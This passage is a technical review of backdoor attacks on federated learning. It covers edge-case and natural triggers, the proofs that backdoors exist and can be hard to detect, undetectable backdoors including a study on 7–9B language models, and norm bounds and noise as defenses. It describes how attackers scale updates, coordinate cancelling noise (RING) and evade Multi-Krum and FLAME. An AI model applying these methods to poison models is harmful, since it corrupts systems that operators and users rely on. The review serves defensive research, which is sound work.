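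None of these tests recreates the conditions of Sun and colleagues. Their 30 target writers made up less than 1% of clients, so only a few clients held the exact handwriting under attack. But almost all clients had some 7s, and the model probably processed these much like the targeted ones. The honest clients of Wang and colleagues also had ordinary 7s, but the Swedish 7s were apparently different enough that the ordinary ones gave little protection. The two papers are therefore compatible. Correct labels on similar inputs protect the model, but an attacker can avoid much of that protection by choosing inputs that have few close matches in the honest data.

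Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of model size, which Sun and colleagues had left open. They ran the data-only attack on a CIFAR-10 model at half, normal and double width, and on text models whose internal representations had 25, 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. Larger models were easier to backdoor. On tweets, planting the backdoor was easy with 100 dimensions or more and became harder below that. A smaller model would give an operator some protection, but the smaller models were worse at their main task.

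### Would these inputs be rare in practice?

Whether Southwest planes are in the tail of CIFAR-10 depends on what the distribution P_X describes. If it describes the dataset itself, they are not, because Wang and colleagues say CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. The planes would then have zero probability, a case that Wang and colleagues meant to exclude. If P_X describes the photos of planes that people might take, Southwest planes are part of it, but they are hardly rare, since Southwest is one of the largest airlines in the United States. Wang and colleagues call their examples "in-distribution" and also treat them as edge cases because the dataset lacks them. They therefore use the wider distribution to show that the inputs are natural and the narrower one to show that they are rare.

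The other examples raise the same problem to different degrees. A Swedish 7 may be unusual among American writers but wouldn't be in a system used in Sweden. Many people write about Athens, while tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos are more likely to be a real edge case, though perhaps not among film enthusiasts. How rare an input is depends on who the clients are, which an attacker may not know.

The Southwest images are also less natural than they might seem. Wang and colleagues rotated each one by 90, 180 and 270 degrees in both the training and test sets, so three quarters of the planes used to measure backdoor accuracy were standing on end or upside down. The model may have learned partly from these odd orientations, which few real photographs of planes would share.

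A population of millions would probably include enough phones with such images to match the 50% test on CIFAR-10, in which honest participants with the right examples appeared twice as often as hostile ones. If 1,000 of ten million phones take part in each round and an attacker controls 0.01% of the ten million, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for model poisoning, a hostile phone takes part about once every ten rounds. For honest phones with the right examples to appear twice as often, only 2,000 of the ten million, or one in 5,000, need to have them. It seems very likely that a larger share of people than that have photographed a Southwest plane, at least in the United States.

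This doesn't settle the matter in the skeptics' favor, because each honest holder in the test had about 98 rare images, whereas a real user might have one among hundreds of other photos. If a phone's corrective effect is proportional to its number of such images, matching the test would take about 98 times as many phones, or 2% of the population. The photos also need correct labels to counteract the backdoor, and phone owners don't usually supply them. On a keyboard, the next word a user types is itself the label, so honest users would regularly counteract a backdoor on any phrase that even a small share of them type and complete normally.

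A real tail input would have to be rarer than most of the examples in *Attack of the Tails*. Such inputs surely exist, since language and photographs contain many unusual combinations. A rarer input makes the attack easier, but fewer people will encounter the backdoor.

### Foreign and natural-looking triggers

Researchers have since tried triggers on either side of the edge-case definition. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, used wholly foreign inputs, such as handwritten digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They argue that foreign images avoid a weakness of edge cases. A model that generalises well may classify an unusual plane correctly, but a photo classifier has no correct class for a digit.

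Their first experiments support the decision to set p = 0 aside. Training on digits changed the malicious clients' models so much that Multi-Krum accepted only 5.5% of the malicious updates. *FLAME*, a defense that groups models by direction, removes outliers and adds noise, accepted 4.5%. Wang and colleagues had been concerned with detecting foreign inputs, which a federated server never sees during training, but here the foreign data made the updates themselves detectable.

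Xu and colleagues then made the attack harder to detect by having each malicious client train a clean model first and keep its poisoned model close to the clean one. Multi-Krum accepted 60.5% of the malicious updates and FLAME accepted 63.25%, and backdoor accuracy was almost 100% against both. So backdoors on foreign inputs are easy to catch only if the attacker makes no effort to hide them.

The group also built a defense, BNGuard. Many image models contain *batch normalisation* layers, which keep running averages of the signals passing through them, and foreign images shift these averages. BNGuard compares the averages across clients, and it kept backdoor accuracy below 10% in nearly all the tests on CIFAR-10. But it works only if the server can inspect each client's model and the model has these layers. Wang and colleagues had removed the layers from their CIFAR-10 model because they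 can reduce accuracy in federated learning.

Foreign triggers could matter for a system that has to classify whatever appears in front of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that trees or house numbers by the roadside could set off a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. When they used photographs of house numbers as triggers for such a classifier, backdoor accuracy was 94% with Multi-Krum and 96% with FLAME. With pictures of clothing, it was only 12% and 25%, so not every foreign image makes a good trigger.

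Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead looked for triggers that fit naturally into ordinary images. Their attack, SABLE, uses an image-editing model to put sunglasses on people's faces, and the backdoored classifier then labels their hair as black. In a second task, a small blue cap above a stop sign makes the classifier classify the stop sign as a different sign. Malicious clients train the model to represent the edited and original images differently, while keeping their updates close to the global model.

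The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent for SABLE and for a simpler attack based on Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, but without its scaling. The FilterFL defense tries to isolate and remove the part of an update that carries a backdoor.

| Server's method | Sunglasses, plain attack | Sunglasses, SABLE | Blue cap, plain attack | Blue cap, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
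| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

SABLE's clearest advantage is against Multi-Krum, but it comes with a loss of ordinary accuracy. On the sunglasses task, ordinary accuracy under Multi-Krum was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the honest clients trained. An operator with a good test set might notice a loss of that size.

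Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches substantially underestimate the threat. Their experiments don't show this directly, because they include no patches and only compare two ways of training on natural-looking triggers. Herath and colleagues also note that natural triggers alone don't reliably get past defenses, which suggests that the training method accounts for much of SABLE's success. The "natural" triggers also differ in how readily they occur, since people already wear sunglasses but someone would have to put a blue cap on a stop sign.

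Both groups assumed a far larger share of attackers than the skeptics consider realistic. Herath and colleagues used eight clients, two of them malicious, all of whom took part in every round. Xu and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious, mostly in a system of 20 clients but also in one with 100. Neither group tested norm clipping on its own. Sunglasses are common enough that honest clients may well have had correctly labelled photos of people wearing them, but Herath and colleagues don't report how many did. Two malicious clients out of eight might outweigh the effect of those photos in every round, but an attacker with one phone in 10,000 would probably still need a trigger that honest users rarely produce.

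## Proofs that backdoors exist and are hard to detect

Wang and colleagues also argued mathematically that backdoors "seem to be an unavoidable defect" of high-capacity models and can be computationally hard to detect. Their three proofs support much narrower claims, and one contains an error. If the broader claims were true in general, it would matter little how well one norm bound did on one dataset.

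### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Theorem 1 derives backdoors from adversarial examples. If small alterations to the attacker's chosen inputs can make an untampered model give the attacker's answers, then under certain conditions a small change to the model's weights produces the same answers on the unaltered inputs.

The theorem concerns a network of fully connected layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a weight matrix W and sets negative results to zero. Wang and colleagues assume that no weight matrix makes any vector longer. The attacker changes the matrix of a single layer from W to W′, and a suitable W′ exists with

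‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

The symbols have these meanings:

- D_edge is the attacker's set of examples, and |D_edge| is how many it contains. D is the set of ordinary examples.
- ε limits the adversarial alterations. For every input in D_edge, some alteration shorter than ε makes the original network give the attacker's answer.
- ρ is the smallest singular value of a matrix X, which has one row for each example in D and D_edge. The row lists the numbers that reach the chosen layer when the network processes that example. If one row is almost a combination of the others, ρ is close to zero.

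The proof constructs the change Δ = W′ − W directly. Let hⱼ be the row of X for example j, written as a column, and let eⱼ be the amount by which the adversarial alteration would shift it. The attacker wants

Δhⱼ = 0 for every ordinary example

Δhⱼ = Weⱼ for every example in D_edge

The first condition leaves the layer's output on ordinary examples unchanged, so the network's answers stay the same. The second makes W′hⱼ equal to W(hⱼ + eⱼ), which is what the original layer would compute for the altered input. The later layers haven't changed, so they turn this output into the attacker's answer.

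Together, the conditions form a system of linear equations, ΔXᵀ = WE, where the columns of E are the shifts eⱼ for the attacker's examples and zeros for the ordinary ones. If XXᵀ is invertible, the smallest solution is

Δ = WE(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

Its size is at most the product of the norms of its three factors. W does not lengthen any vector. The earlier layers do not lengthen the shifts either, so each shift is at most ε long and E has a norm of at most ε√|D_edge|. The third factor, (XXᵀ)⁻¹X, has norm 1/ρ. Wang and colleagues state the result for the operator norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, but the same steps also limit the Euclidean length that a server clips.

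The CIFAR-10 attack on Southwest planes used 784 images under a norm limit of 2. With illustrative values of ε = 0.5 and ρ = 10, the theorem would guarantee a backdoor within √784 × 0.5 / 10 = 1.4 of the current model. An update of that length would fit under the limit, but averaging over ten clients would shrink its effect to 0.14.

To plant the backdoor in one round, the attacker needs one within 2/10 = 0.2, which the theorem guarantees only if ρ is at least 70. Here ρ can't be that large. It is at most the distance between the two most similar rows divided by √2, so every pair of rows would have to be at least 99 apart. With the pixel scaling that Wang and colleagues used, two CIFAR-10 images are at most about 78 apart on average, and layers that never lengthen a vector can't move them further apart. A backdoor within 0.2 might still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

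### Does the theorem apply to real networks?

XXᵀ has one row and one column per example, so it can be invertible only if the layer receives at least as many numbers as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the fully connected layer in Wang and colleagues' model for that task receives only 512 numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to that layer with the full dataset. It could apply to a small sample, but it would then guarantee nothing about ordinary images outside that sample.

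One NeurIPS reviewer doubted the assumption for a related reason. The numbers inside neural networks tend to be highly correlated, so X usually has many redundant rows. The reviewer asked whether this made the upper bound vacuous, and it does for the theorem as stated.

However, invertibility is a stricter condition than the attacker needs. The equations still have a solution when ordinary rows are redundant, as long as none of the attacker's rows is a combination of the other rows. Redundancy among ordinary examples can help the attacker, because it leaves more directions in which the weights can change without affecting those examples. The 784 planes would still be too many for a layer that receives 512 numbers. A backdoor also only has to preserve the final answers on ordinary inputs, not the layer's exact output. So the failure of the assumption weakens the proof but doesn't rule out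 small backdoors.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, which is a bigger problem for the argument about federated learning. An attacker would need the rows of X for everyone's private data to compute those weights from the formula. A real attacker has to search for a backdoor by training on the data they have, then get the server to adopt it through a few bounded updates. Honest clients also keep changing all the layers, so weights that solve the equations in one round may not solve them in the next.

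The upper bound also doesn't depend on how rare the attacker's inputs are. It would apply to the ordinary 7s that Sun and colleagues used if X met the condition, yet a norm bound of 3 largely stopped their backdoor. Having bad weights nearby is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed.

### Targets that resemble ordinary data

Wang and colleagues also derived a lower bound, which does favor unusual targets. Subtracting the condition for an ordinary example j from the condition for an attacker's example i gives Δ(hᵢ − hⱼ) = Weᵢ, and therefore

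‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖Weᵢ‖ / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

If the two examples look almost the same to the layer, the denominator is small and the weights have to change a lot. For instance, if Weᵢ has length 0.4 and the examples are 0.1 apart, the change must have a norm of at least 4, twice the CIFAR-10 limit. If they are 4 apart, the minimum is only 0.1. (The theorem as printed has the layer's whole output on the altered input in the numerator, but the proof supports only the shift, Weᵢ.)

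In the original version, Wang and colleagues concluded that "this construction" fails when targets lie very close to ordinary data. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote more generally that the change to the model can't be small. The original conclusion is the right one, because the bound covers only changes to one layer that leave its output on ordinary examples exactly the same. A backdoor spread over several layers might be smaller.

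The bound also concerns distance, not probability, so it supports choosing inputs that the model represents differently from ordinary inputs, whether or not they are rare.

### Are backdoors unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which they call a major open problem. This follows if a defense must produce a network that no small change to the weights could corrupt. But a server only has to keep the attacker from making that change. If the server trained only on devices it could trust, the model would still have adversarial examples, and a small change to its weights might still corrupt it, but no client would have planted a backdoor.

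The claim about high-capacity models has better support from *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025). It gives a formal model of backdoor attacks on binary classification, in which memorization capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable. Roughly, a model that can memorize extra examples can also learn a backdoor. This fits the finding that larger models were easier to attack. But the same work also proves that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training can either detect the corrupted examples or produce a classifier that resists the backdoor.

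Fenaux, Wang and colleagues argue in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that no single type of defense covers every attack on federated learning. Size limits and outlier filters work best against updates that differ greatly from honest ones, while fine-tuning the model on clean data works best against weakly planted backdoors. Their three best combinations of the two types withstood every attack they tried, even when the attackers saw all the honest updates before sending their own.

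These tests don't prove that the combinations are secure, and Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that some combination closes the gap completely. The winning combinations also require clean data and access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Still, the tests are evidence against calling backdoors unavoidable in general. Theorem 1 supports the narrower claim that, in a sufficiently wide network, corrupted weights can lie close to good ones.

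### Checking a network against a reference

Proposition 1 concerns a defender who tries to detect a backdoor using the trained network f and a reference function g that gives the correct output for every input. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether f and g agree everywhere on [0,1]ⁿ, the set of inputs with n numbers between 0 and 1, is NP-hard. A method that always did this in polynomial time would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

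The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses at once. In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause contributes 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it isn't, and with m clauses the network outputs

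max(0, number of satisfied clauses − m + 1)

The output is 1 if all m clauses are satisfied and 0 otherwise. If a fractional input gives a positive output, some input of 0s and 1s does too, because rounding in the right way never lowers the output. The reference g always outputs 0. The two functions therefore differ on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so anyone who could always tell quickly whether they differ could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

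This worst-case result rules out (unless P = NP) a polynomial-time method that works for every possible network, including those built to encode hard puzzles. It gives no reason to think that networks backdoored through federated training are among the hard cases.

Checking whether a model exactly matches a perfect reference function is also the wrong test for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model differed from such a reference on many images before any attack. A defender wants to know whether someone planted particular errors, and may be satisfied with a method that usually finds them. A defender who had a perfect reference could use it instead of the trained model.

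### A backdoor in a tiny region

In Proposition 2, Wang and colleagues try to show that gradient-based searches will miss a backdoor on sufficiently rare inputs. They assume inputs are uniformly distributed over [0,1]ⁿ and compare two one-neuron networks, one that outputs 0 everywhere and one that outputs max(0, x̄ − 1/2), where x̄ is the average of the n inputs. The networks differ only when x̄ is above 1/2.

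The probability of this region is exactly one half, not exponentially small as Wang and colleagues state. Each number is 1/2 on average, so by symmetry x̄ is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. They cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average lands far from its expected value, but here the threshold is the expected value. The full proof in the appendix repeats the mistake and gives a bound of e^(−n/2). The NeurIPS version replaces "exponentially low" with "vanishingly small", which is also wrong.

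A higher threshold repairs the construction. Let the second network output max(0, x̄ − 3/4), so that the two differ only when the sum is above 3n/4. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(x̄ ≥ 1/2 + 1/4) ≤ e^(−2n(1/4)²) = e^(−n/8)

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the bound is e^(−384), or less than 1 in 10^166. The backdoor still exists, because the second network outputs 1/4 when every input number is 1. Below the threshold, both networks output 0 and have zero gradient, so a search that starts at a random point and follows the output's gradient will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

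Even the corrected version has little bearing on practical detection. A defender who can read the weights would find this backdoor at once, since x̄ − 3/4 is largest when all the inputs are 1. The defender could also reach that input directly by following the gradient of x̄ − 3/4, taken before the neuron sets negative values to zero.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked how strong the proposition's assumption of a uniform distribution was, and another asked whether the edge-case sets in the experiments really had exponentially small probability. Almost all uniformly random images look like noise, so the assumption is very unrealistic for photographs. A phrase that one user in a million types is rare, but its probability is still vastly higher than 1 in 10^166. Ordinary users would never set off a backdoor with odds that small by accident, so it would suit only an attacker who supplies the trigger.

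### Stronger results on undetectability

Cryptographers have since proved much stronger results, but these assume an attacker with more control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). Only someone with the secret key can produce the trigger, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only queries the model can detect the backdoor. They also hid backdoors from defenders who can read all the weights, but only in simple networks with random features.

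Two groups have extended this to deeper networks:

- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, made the honest and backdoored models almost identical in distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The attacker has to choose the random first layer, which then stays fixed throughout training.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the weights and masking it with noise. They proved that detecting the pattern is at least as hard as a statistical problem called Sparse PCA, which researchers believe to be intractable. The attacker needs full control of the weights and has to add an artificial trigger to each image.

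An ordinary client in federated learning has neither kind of control, because the server chooses the starting model and averages each client's update with many others. These results could apply to a malicious operator, or perhaps to a client who replaces the whole model, but they don't show that a few bounded updates can plant an undetectable backdoor.

One result on data poisoning favors the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender who can read the weights and has equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, a simple secret rule gave the attacker 86–94% accuracy and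 the defender 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko proves that the defender can reconstruct the rule from such examples, but not that the defender can find the examples or notice the backdoor. In the experiments, an existing search method recovered enough information from the model itself when the trigger was fairly simple, but it usually failed when ten separate strings had to appear together. With an edge-case backdoor, finding examples is likely to be the hard part, because the attacker deliberately chooses inputs that the operator rarely sees.

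## Norm bounds and noise against rare-input backdoors

Wang and colleagues' proofs don't settle whether a server can keep a rare-input backdoor out of a model in practice. The experiments seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues largely stopped their backdoor with a norm bound of 3, while Wang and colleagues got theirs past a bound of 2. Lycklama and colleagues found that much of the conflict comes from which inputs the backdoor targets. In their tests, a well-chosen bound kept out backdoors on common inputs. On rare inputs, it stopped an attacker who took part in a single round but only slowed down one who took part in every round.

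### How small pushes add up

A norm bound limits the length of an update but not its direction, so a hostile client can push the model towards the same backdoored version every time it takes part. Whether these pushes add up depends on how much of them honest clients' updates undo in between.

A toy model shows how much this matters. Let x be the distance the model has moved towards the backdoor, and suppose honest training undoes a fraction c of that distance each round. With a bound B, n clients per round and one attacker in every round,

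x_next = (1 − c) · x + B/n

The distance grows until honest clients undo as much per round as the attacker adds, which happens at x = B/(n · c).

With a bound of 3 and 30 clients per round, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, each push is 0.1. If the backdoor starts working at a distance of 2 and honest clients undo 20% of the distance each round, x never exceeds 0.5, and the attack fails however long it continues. If they undo only 1%, the limit is 10, and the model reaches a distance of 2 after 23 rounds.

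Halving the bound to 1.5 would only delay the second attack to round 51. To stop it, the server would need a bound below 0.6, which would probably shrink many honest updates too.

In real training, honest clients don't undo a fixed fraction, and the attacker can change direction as the model changes. But the toy model predicts that a moderate bound should block backdoors that honest clients correct strongly and only delay those they hardly correct.

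### Common and rare targets under the same bound

Lycklama and colleagues took two pairs of targets from earlier papers. For digits, the common target was 7s from 30 ordinary writers, and the rare one was European-style 7s with a bar through the middle. The attacker wanted the model to classify both as 1s. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the common target was green cars, labelled as birds, and the rare one was Southwest planes, labelled as trucks. The digit experiment tested ordinary and unusual 7s on the same model under the same bound, a comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' work.

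The digit task had 3,383 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. The photo task had 100 clients, 40 of which took part in each round. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled one client per round, either in a single round or in every round. The models were already 88% accurate on digits and 80% accurate on photos when the attacks began.

The first experiments tested fixed bounds against an attacker who targeted common inputs in every round. A bound of 1 on digits and 5 on photos stopped the backdoor with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. Bounds of 10 on digits and 30 on photos were too loose, while 0.1 on digits and 1 on photos slowed honest training unnecessarily. A fixed bound also becomes looser relative to honest updates, which usually shrink as the model converges.

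They therefore set the bound in each round at 1.5 times the median norm of that round's updates. This partly answers how an operator should choose the bound, a question Sun and colleagues had left open. It also suits secure aggregation, because clients can report the norms of their own updates and a few false reports can't shift the median much. The bound was between 0.24 and 0.86 on digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on photos. The multiplier still needs tuning, but Lycklama and colleagues expect it to depend less on the model than a fixed bound does.

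The results were as follows:

| Attack | Common targets | Rare targets |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Worked, but almost disappeared within a few rounds | Worked, and lasted at least 200 rounds on digits |
| One round, with bound | Failed | Failed |
| Every round, with bound | Backdoor accuracy stayed below 10% | Backdoor accuracy reached 50% after about 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photos |

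As the toy model predicts, the norm bound blocked the common backdoors completely, even though the attacker took part in every round, but the rare ones eventually got in. On photos, the delay was long enough that an operator might finish training before the rare backdoors got in, at least if training lasted only a few hundred rounds.

More attackers per round could overcome the bound on common targets too. On digits, backdoor accuracy was close to zero with up to two hostile clients out of 30 but exceeded 50% with eight. On photos, it was low with up to two out of 40 and exceeded 50% with 20. To backdoor common inputs, the attacker needed to control somewhere between a tenth and half of the clients in each round, which seems infeasible in a system with millions of phones.

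The bound also removed much of the advantage of controlling the whole device rather than only its training data. Lycklama and colleagues describe data poisoning as similarly effective to model poisoning against rare targets, but they count anything within 50% of model poisoning's accuracy as similar, which is a loose standard. Still, an attacker who only corrupts training data can apparently make real progress under a tight bound.

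Lycklama and colleagues report in an appendix that when they loosened the norm bound, backdoors on common inputs already succeeded to a significant degree at 15 times the median norm, while untargeted attacks started to have an effect only at around 30 times. An operator who tested a bound only against untargeted attacks could therefore choose one that lets backdoors in.

### Memorisation

Lycklama and colleagues explain the success of rare targets by *memorisation*, a model's ability to learn individual examples that don't follow any general pattern. Large datasets usually have a long tail of these examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles. Their explanation draws on theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued that a model has to memorise some of these examples to reach the best accuracy. If so, the ability that lets a model learn a few honest users' unusual handwriting also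 lets it learn an attacker's labels for unusual handwriting.

Two further tests support this. In the first, the attacker's targets were images of random noise, which resemble no honest client's data. Under the norm bound, an attacker who participated in every round got the model to memorise these images almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. Data poisoning worked about as well as model poisoning in this test.

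The second test added a small pattern of pixels to the common targets, which had resisted the attack until then. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and more than 25 on photos. This test is the more convincing of the two because the underlying pictures were unchanged and only the mark made them unusual. It also suggests that an attacker who can add a mark when the model is in use doesn't need to look for naturally rare inputs.

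The tests don't separate memorisation from the lack of correction by honest clients. A noise image is easy to keep in the model partly because no honest client has a similar image with a different label. Separating the two explanations requires giving honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs. When Wang and colleagues did this, their attack became weaker. Both explanations are probably right, because the model has the capacity to store an occasional unusual example and few clients have data that would correct it.

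If memorisation is the cause, tightening the bound is a poor remedy. The server can't distinguish a mislabelled European 7 from a correctly labelled one because it has access to neither, and updates containing either must fit under the same bound. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound can't block attacks on the tail "without sabotaging the model's ability to learn less representative data points". Users with unusual handwriting or phrasing would lose the most.

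### How much protection remains

Despite these results, Lycklama and colleagues recommend norm bounds. Without a bound, an attacker needs to be selected only once to replace the model, and in a large system a hostile client probably will be selected. A bound forces the attacker to participate repeatedly. They estimate that this would require controlling more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment.

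The first half of this argument is well supported, but the second is weaker because the attacker on rare targets took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients on the digit task and 2.5% on the photo task. The attack's success in these runs doesn't show that an attacker who takes part less often would fail. Wang and colleagues reported success with an attacker in every tenth round, or 0.33% of clients on the digit task, though under a looser bound.

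The toy model suggests that how often the attacker takes part matters a great deal. If the attacker takes part in only one round in ten and honest clients undo 1% per round, the limit falls from 10 to about 1, and the backdoor never reaches the distance of 2 that it needs. But if honest clients undo only 0.1% per round, the limit is about 10 again. So the share of attackers below which a bound is safe depends on how rare the target is.

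Fenaux and colleagues also tested norm bounding alone against their attacker who sees the honest updates first and knows the server's defense. On CIFAR-10, with 20 clients all participating in every round, one hostile client defeated both norm bounding and Krum. Two were enough to defeat median-of-means, which takes the median of several group averages. To get past the norm bound, the attacker only had to scale its own update to the permitted length, without seeing the other updates. This gave a backdoor accuracy of 90% or more while ordinary accuracy stayed near 88%.

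One client in 20 is 5% of each round, a larger share than in the main RoFL tests. The triggers were artificial patterns, so the result fits the finding that an added mark turns a common input into a rare one. With eight hostile clients, the attack worked at every bound that Fenaux and colleagues tried. Tighter bounds delayed the attack but reduced accuracy by up to 20%.

Krum followed by fine-tuning on clean data worked best. With 2,000 clean images, it left backdoor accuracy between 5% and 36% across one to eight attackers, and ordinary accuracy fell by about 4 points at most. Fenaux and colleagues count any backdoor accuracy under 50% as a successful defense, which is lenient if the backdoor does serious harm. Norm bounding followed by the same fine-tuning worked against one or two attackers but failed against four. With only 500 clean images, the Krum combination still worked, but fine-tuning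 lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 to 18 points.

Fine-tuning might be less effective against a backdoor that uses a natural rare input. Clean data drawn from ordinary photographs would contain few Southwest planes, so fine-tuning on it would do little to correct how the model classifies them. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test such targets.

### Weak noise and differential privacy

Lycklama and colleagues suggest adding noise to limit memorisation, since it obscures any small change that a few clients make to the model. Sun and colleagues used light noise, which researchers call *weak* differential privacy because it is too little for a useful privacy guarantee. Each round reveals a little more about the clients, so a guarantee has to account for all the rounds together.

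Formal differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ by one client (or, in a weaker version, by one training example). Training satisfies it if, for every set A of possible models,

P(model from D is in A) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in A) + δ

where D and D′ are the two datasets. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

In the formula, let A be the set of models that contain a particular backdoor, and let D include one hostile client that D′ excludes. If honest training alone would produce such a model with a probability of 1 in 1,000, then ε = 1 keeps the probability with the attacker to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, ignoring δ. This holds however rare the input that triggers the backdoor is, and for any strategy the hostile client uses within the norm bound.

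The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows, since the factor for k hostile clients is e^(kε). For ten clients and ε = 1, it is about 22,000, so the formula no longer rules anything out. This is hard to avoid in a useful model, because a keyboard has to learn new phrases that many people type, and the training procedure can't verify whether those people are honest.

If the guarantee covers single training examples, a hostile client with hundreds of poisoned examples counts hundreds of times. Defending against hostile clients therefore requires the client-level version, in which the server limits the size of each client's whole contribution and adds noise to mask it.

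### Early tests of noise as a defense

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared these options on four tasks over 300 rounds, with one attacker in each round. In this paper's *local* differential privacy, clients add noise while they train, which protects single examples. In the *central* version, the server clips updates and adds noise to protect whole clients.

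The attacker wanted the model to read digits with one altered pixel as 0, classify red cars as cats, finish sentences about London with chosen words, and treat tweets containing "I feel great" as negative. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent, under the stricter privacy setting where there were two. The last column shows how much central noise lowers ordinary accuracy.

| Task | No defense | Norm bound | Bound and weak noise | Local | Central | Ordinary accuracy, no defense → central |
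|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 88 | 37 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 92 → 78 |
| Photos | 90 | 26 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 84 → 78 |
| Next word | 78–83 | 60–70 | 55–60 | 43–55 | 39–50 | 20 → 16 |
| Tweets | 95 | 43 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 80 → 55 |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both versions of differential privacy defend better than norm bounding or weak noise. The digit results make this advantage look smaller. The 37% backdoor accuracy in the table is for a norm bound of 5. With a bound of 3, it was 7%, almost as low as with central differential privacy, and ordinary accuracy stayed near 90%, compared with 78% under central differential privacy. On tweets, the model trained with central noise was right only 55% of the time on a task with two possible answers, little better than random guessing.

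Looser privacy settings kept more ordinary accuracy but lost much of the protection against backdoors. With ε = 8 on digits and ε = 6 on photos, central noise left backdoor accuracy at 38% and 48%, which is no better than the norm bounds in the table. A formal privacy guarantee therefore does not by itself show that a model resists backdoors, since the amount of noise and the tightness of the clipping both affect resistance.

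The defenses did worst on the next-word task, which is the closest of the four to a phone keyboard. Few Reddit users would have written the exact London sentences, so honest clients may have done little to counteract the backdoor, although Naseri and colleagues didn't choose the sentences for their rarity. Each round also had only about ten clients, one of them hostile. A real keyboard deployment would dilute a single attacker far more.

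They also found that local differential privacy is risky because it relies on clients to add the noise. When attackers left it out, the backdoor was stronger than with no defense, because only the honest updates were noisy.

### Attackers who hide behind the noise

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in more detail. In its experiments, clients add noise to protect single training examples, and the server runs one of six defenses that inspect individual updates. The noise from honest clients interferes with those defenses because it makes all updates look far apart and unrelated, so a poisoned update with the same kind of noise no longer stands out. An attacker who leaves out the noise has a stronger backdoor but is easier for several of the defenses to spot.

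Their attack, RING, avoids this trade-off. Hostile clients agree on noise that looks normal in each update but cancels out when the server adds the updates together, much as the masks in secure aggregation do. RING's backdoor accuracy averaged 90.3% across the datasets and defenses, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none.

Attackers made up a large share of the clients in most experiments, with six among the 30 in each round. The smallest group was two, or 6.7%, and two attackers were easier to catch because their noise vectors were exact opposites. When the server instead picked clients at random and 5% of all clients were attackers, backdoor accuracy varied between 21% and 85%, because only about half of the rounds included two or more attackers. When 10% were attackers, accuracy was at least 81%.

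One of the tasks used a rare-input backdoor, Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack on tweets. When the server had no further defense, the attackers hardly needed RING, because backdoor accuracy was already 93% with two hostile clients out of 30 adding noise just as honest clients did. Under the same conditions, a backdoor on digits with a visible white square reached only 41%. This difference is weak evidence that noise is especially poor at suppressing rare-input backdoors in general, because the two tasks used different models and the tweet model's ordinary accuracy was only 65%.

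Li and colleagues also tried adding noise on the server, on top of the clients' noise. On digits, the amount that cut backdoor accuracy from 99.9% to 42.5% also cut ordinary accuracy from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. This was partly because honest updates carried two layers of noise, while hostile ones effectively carried one.

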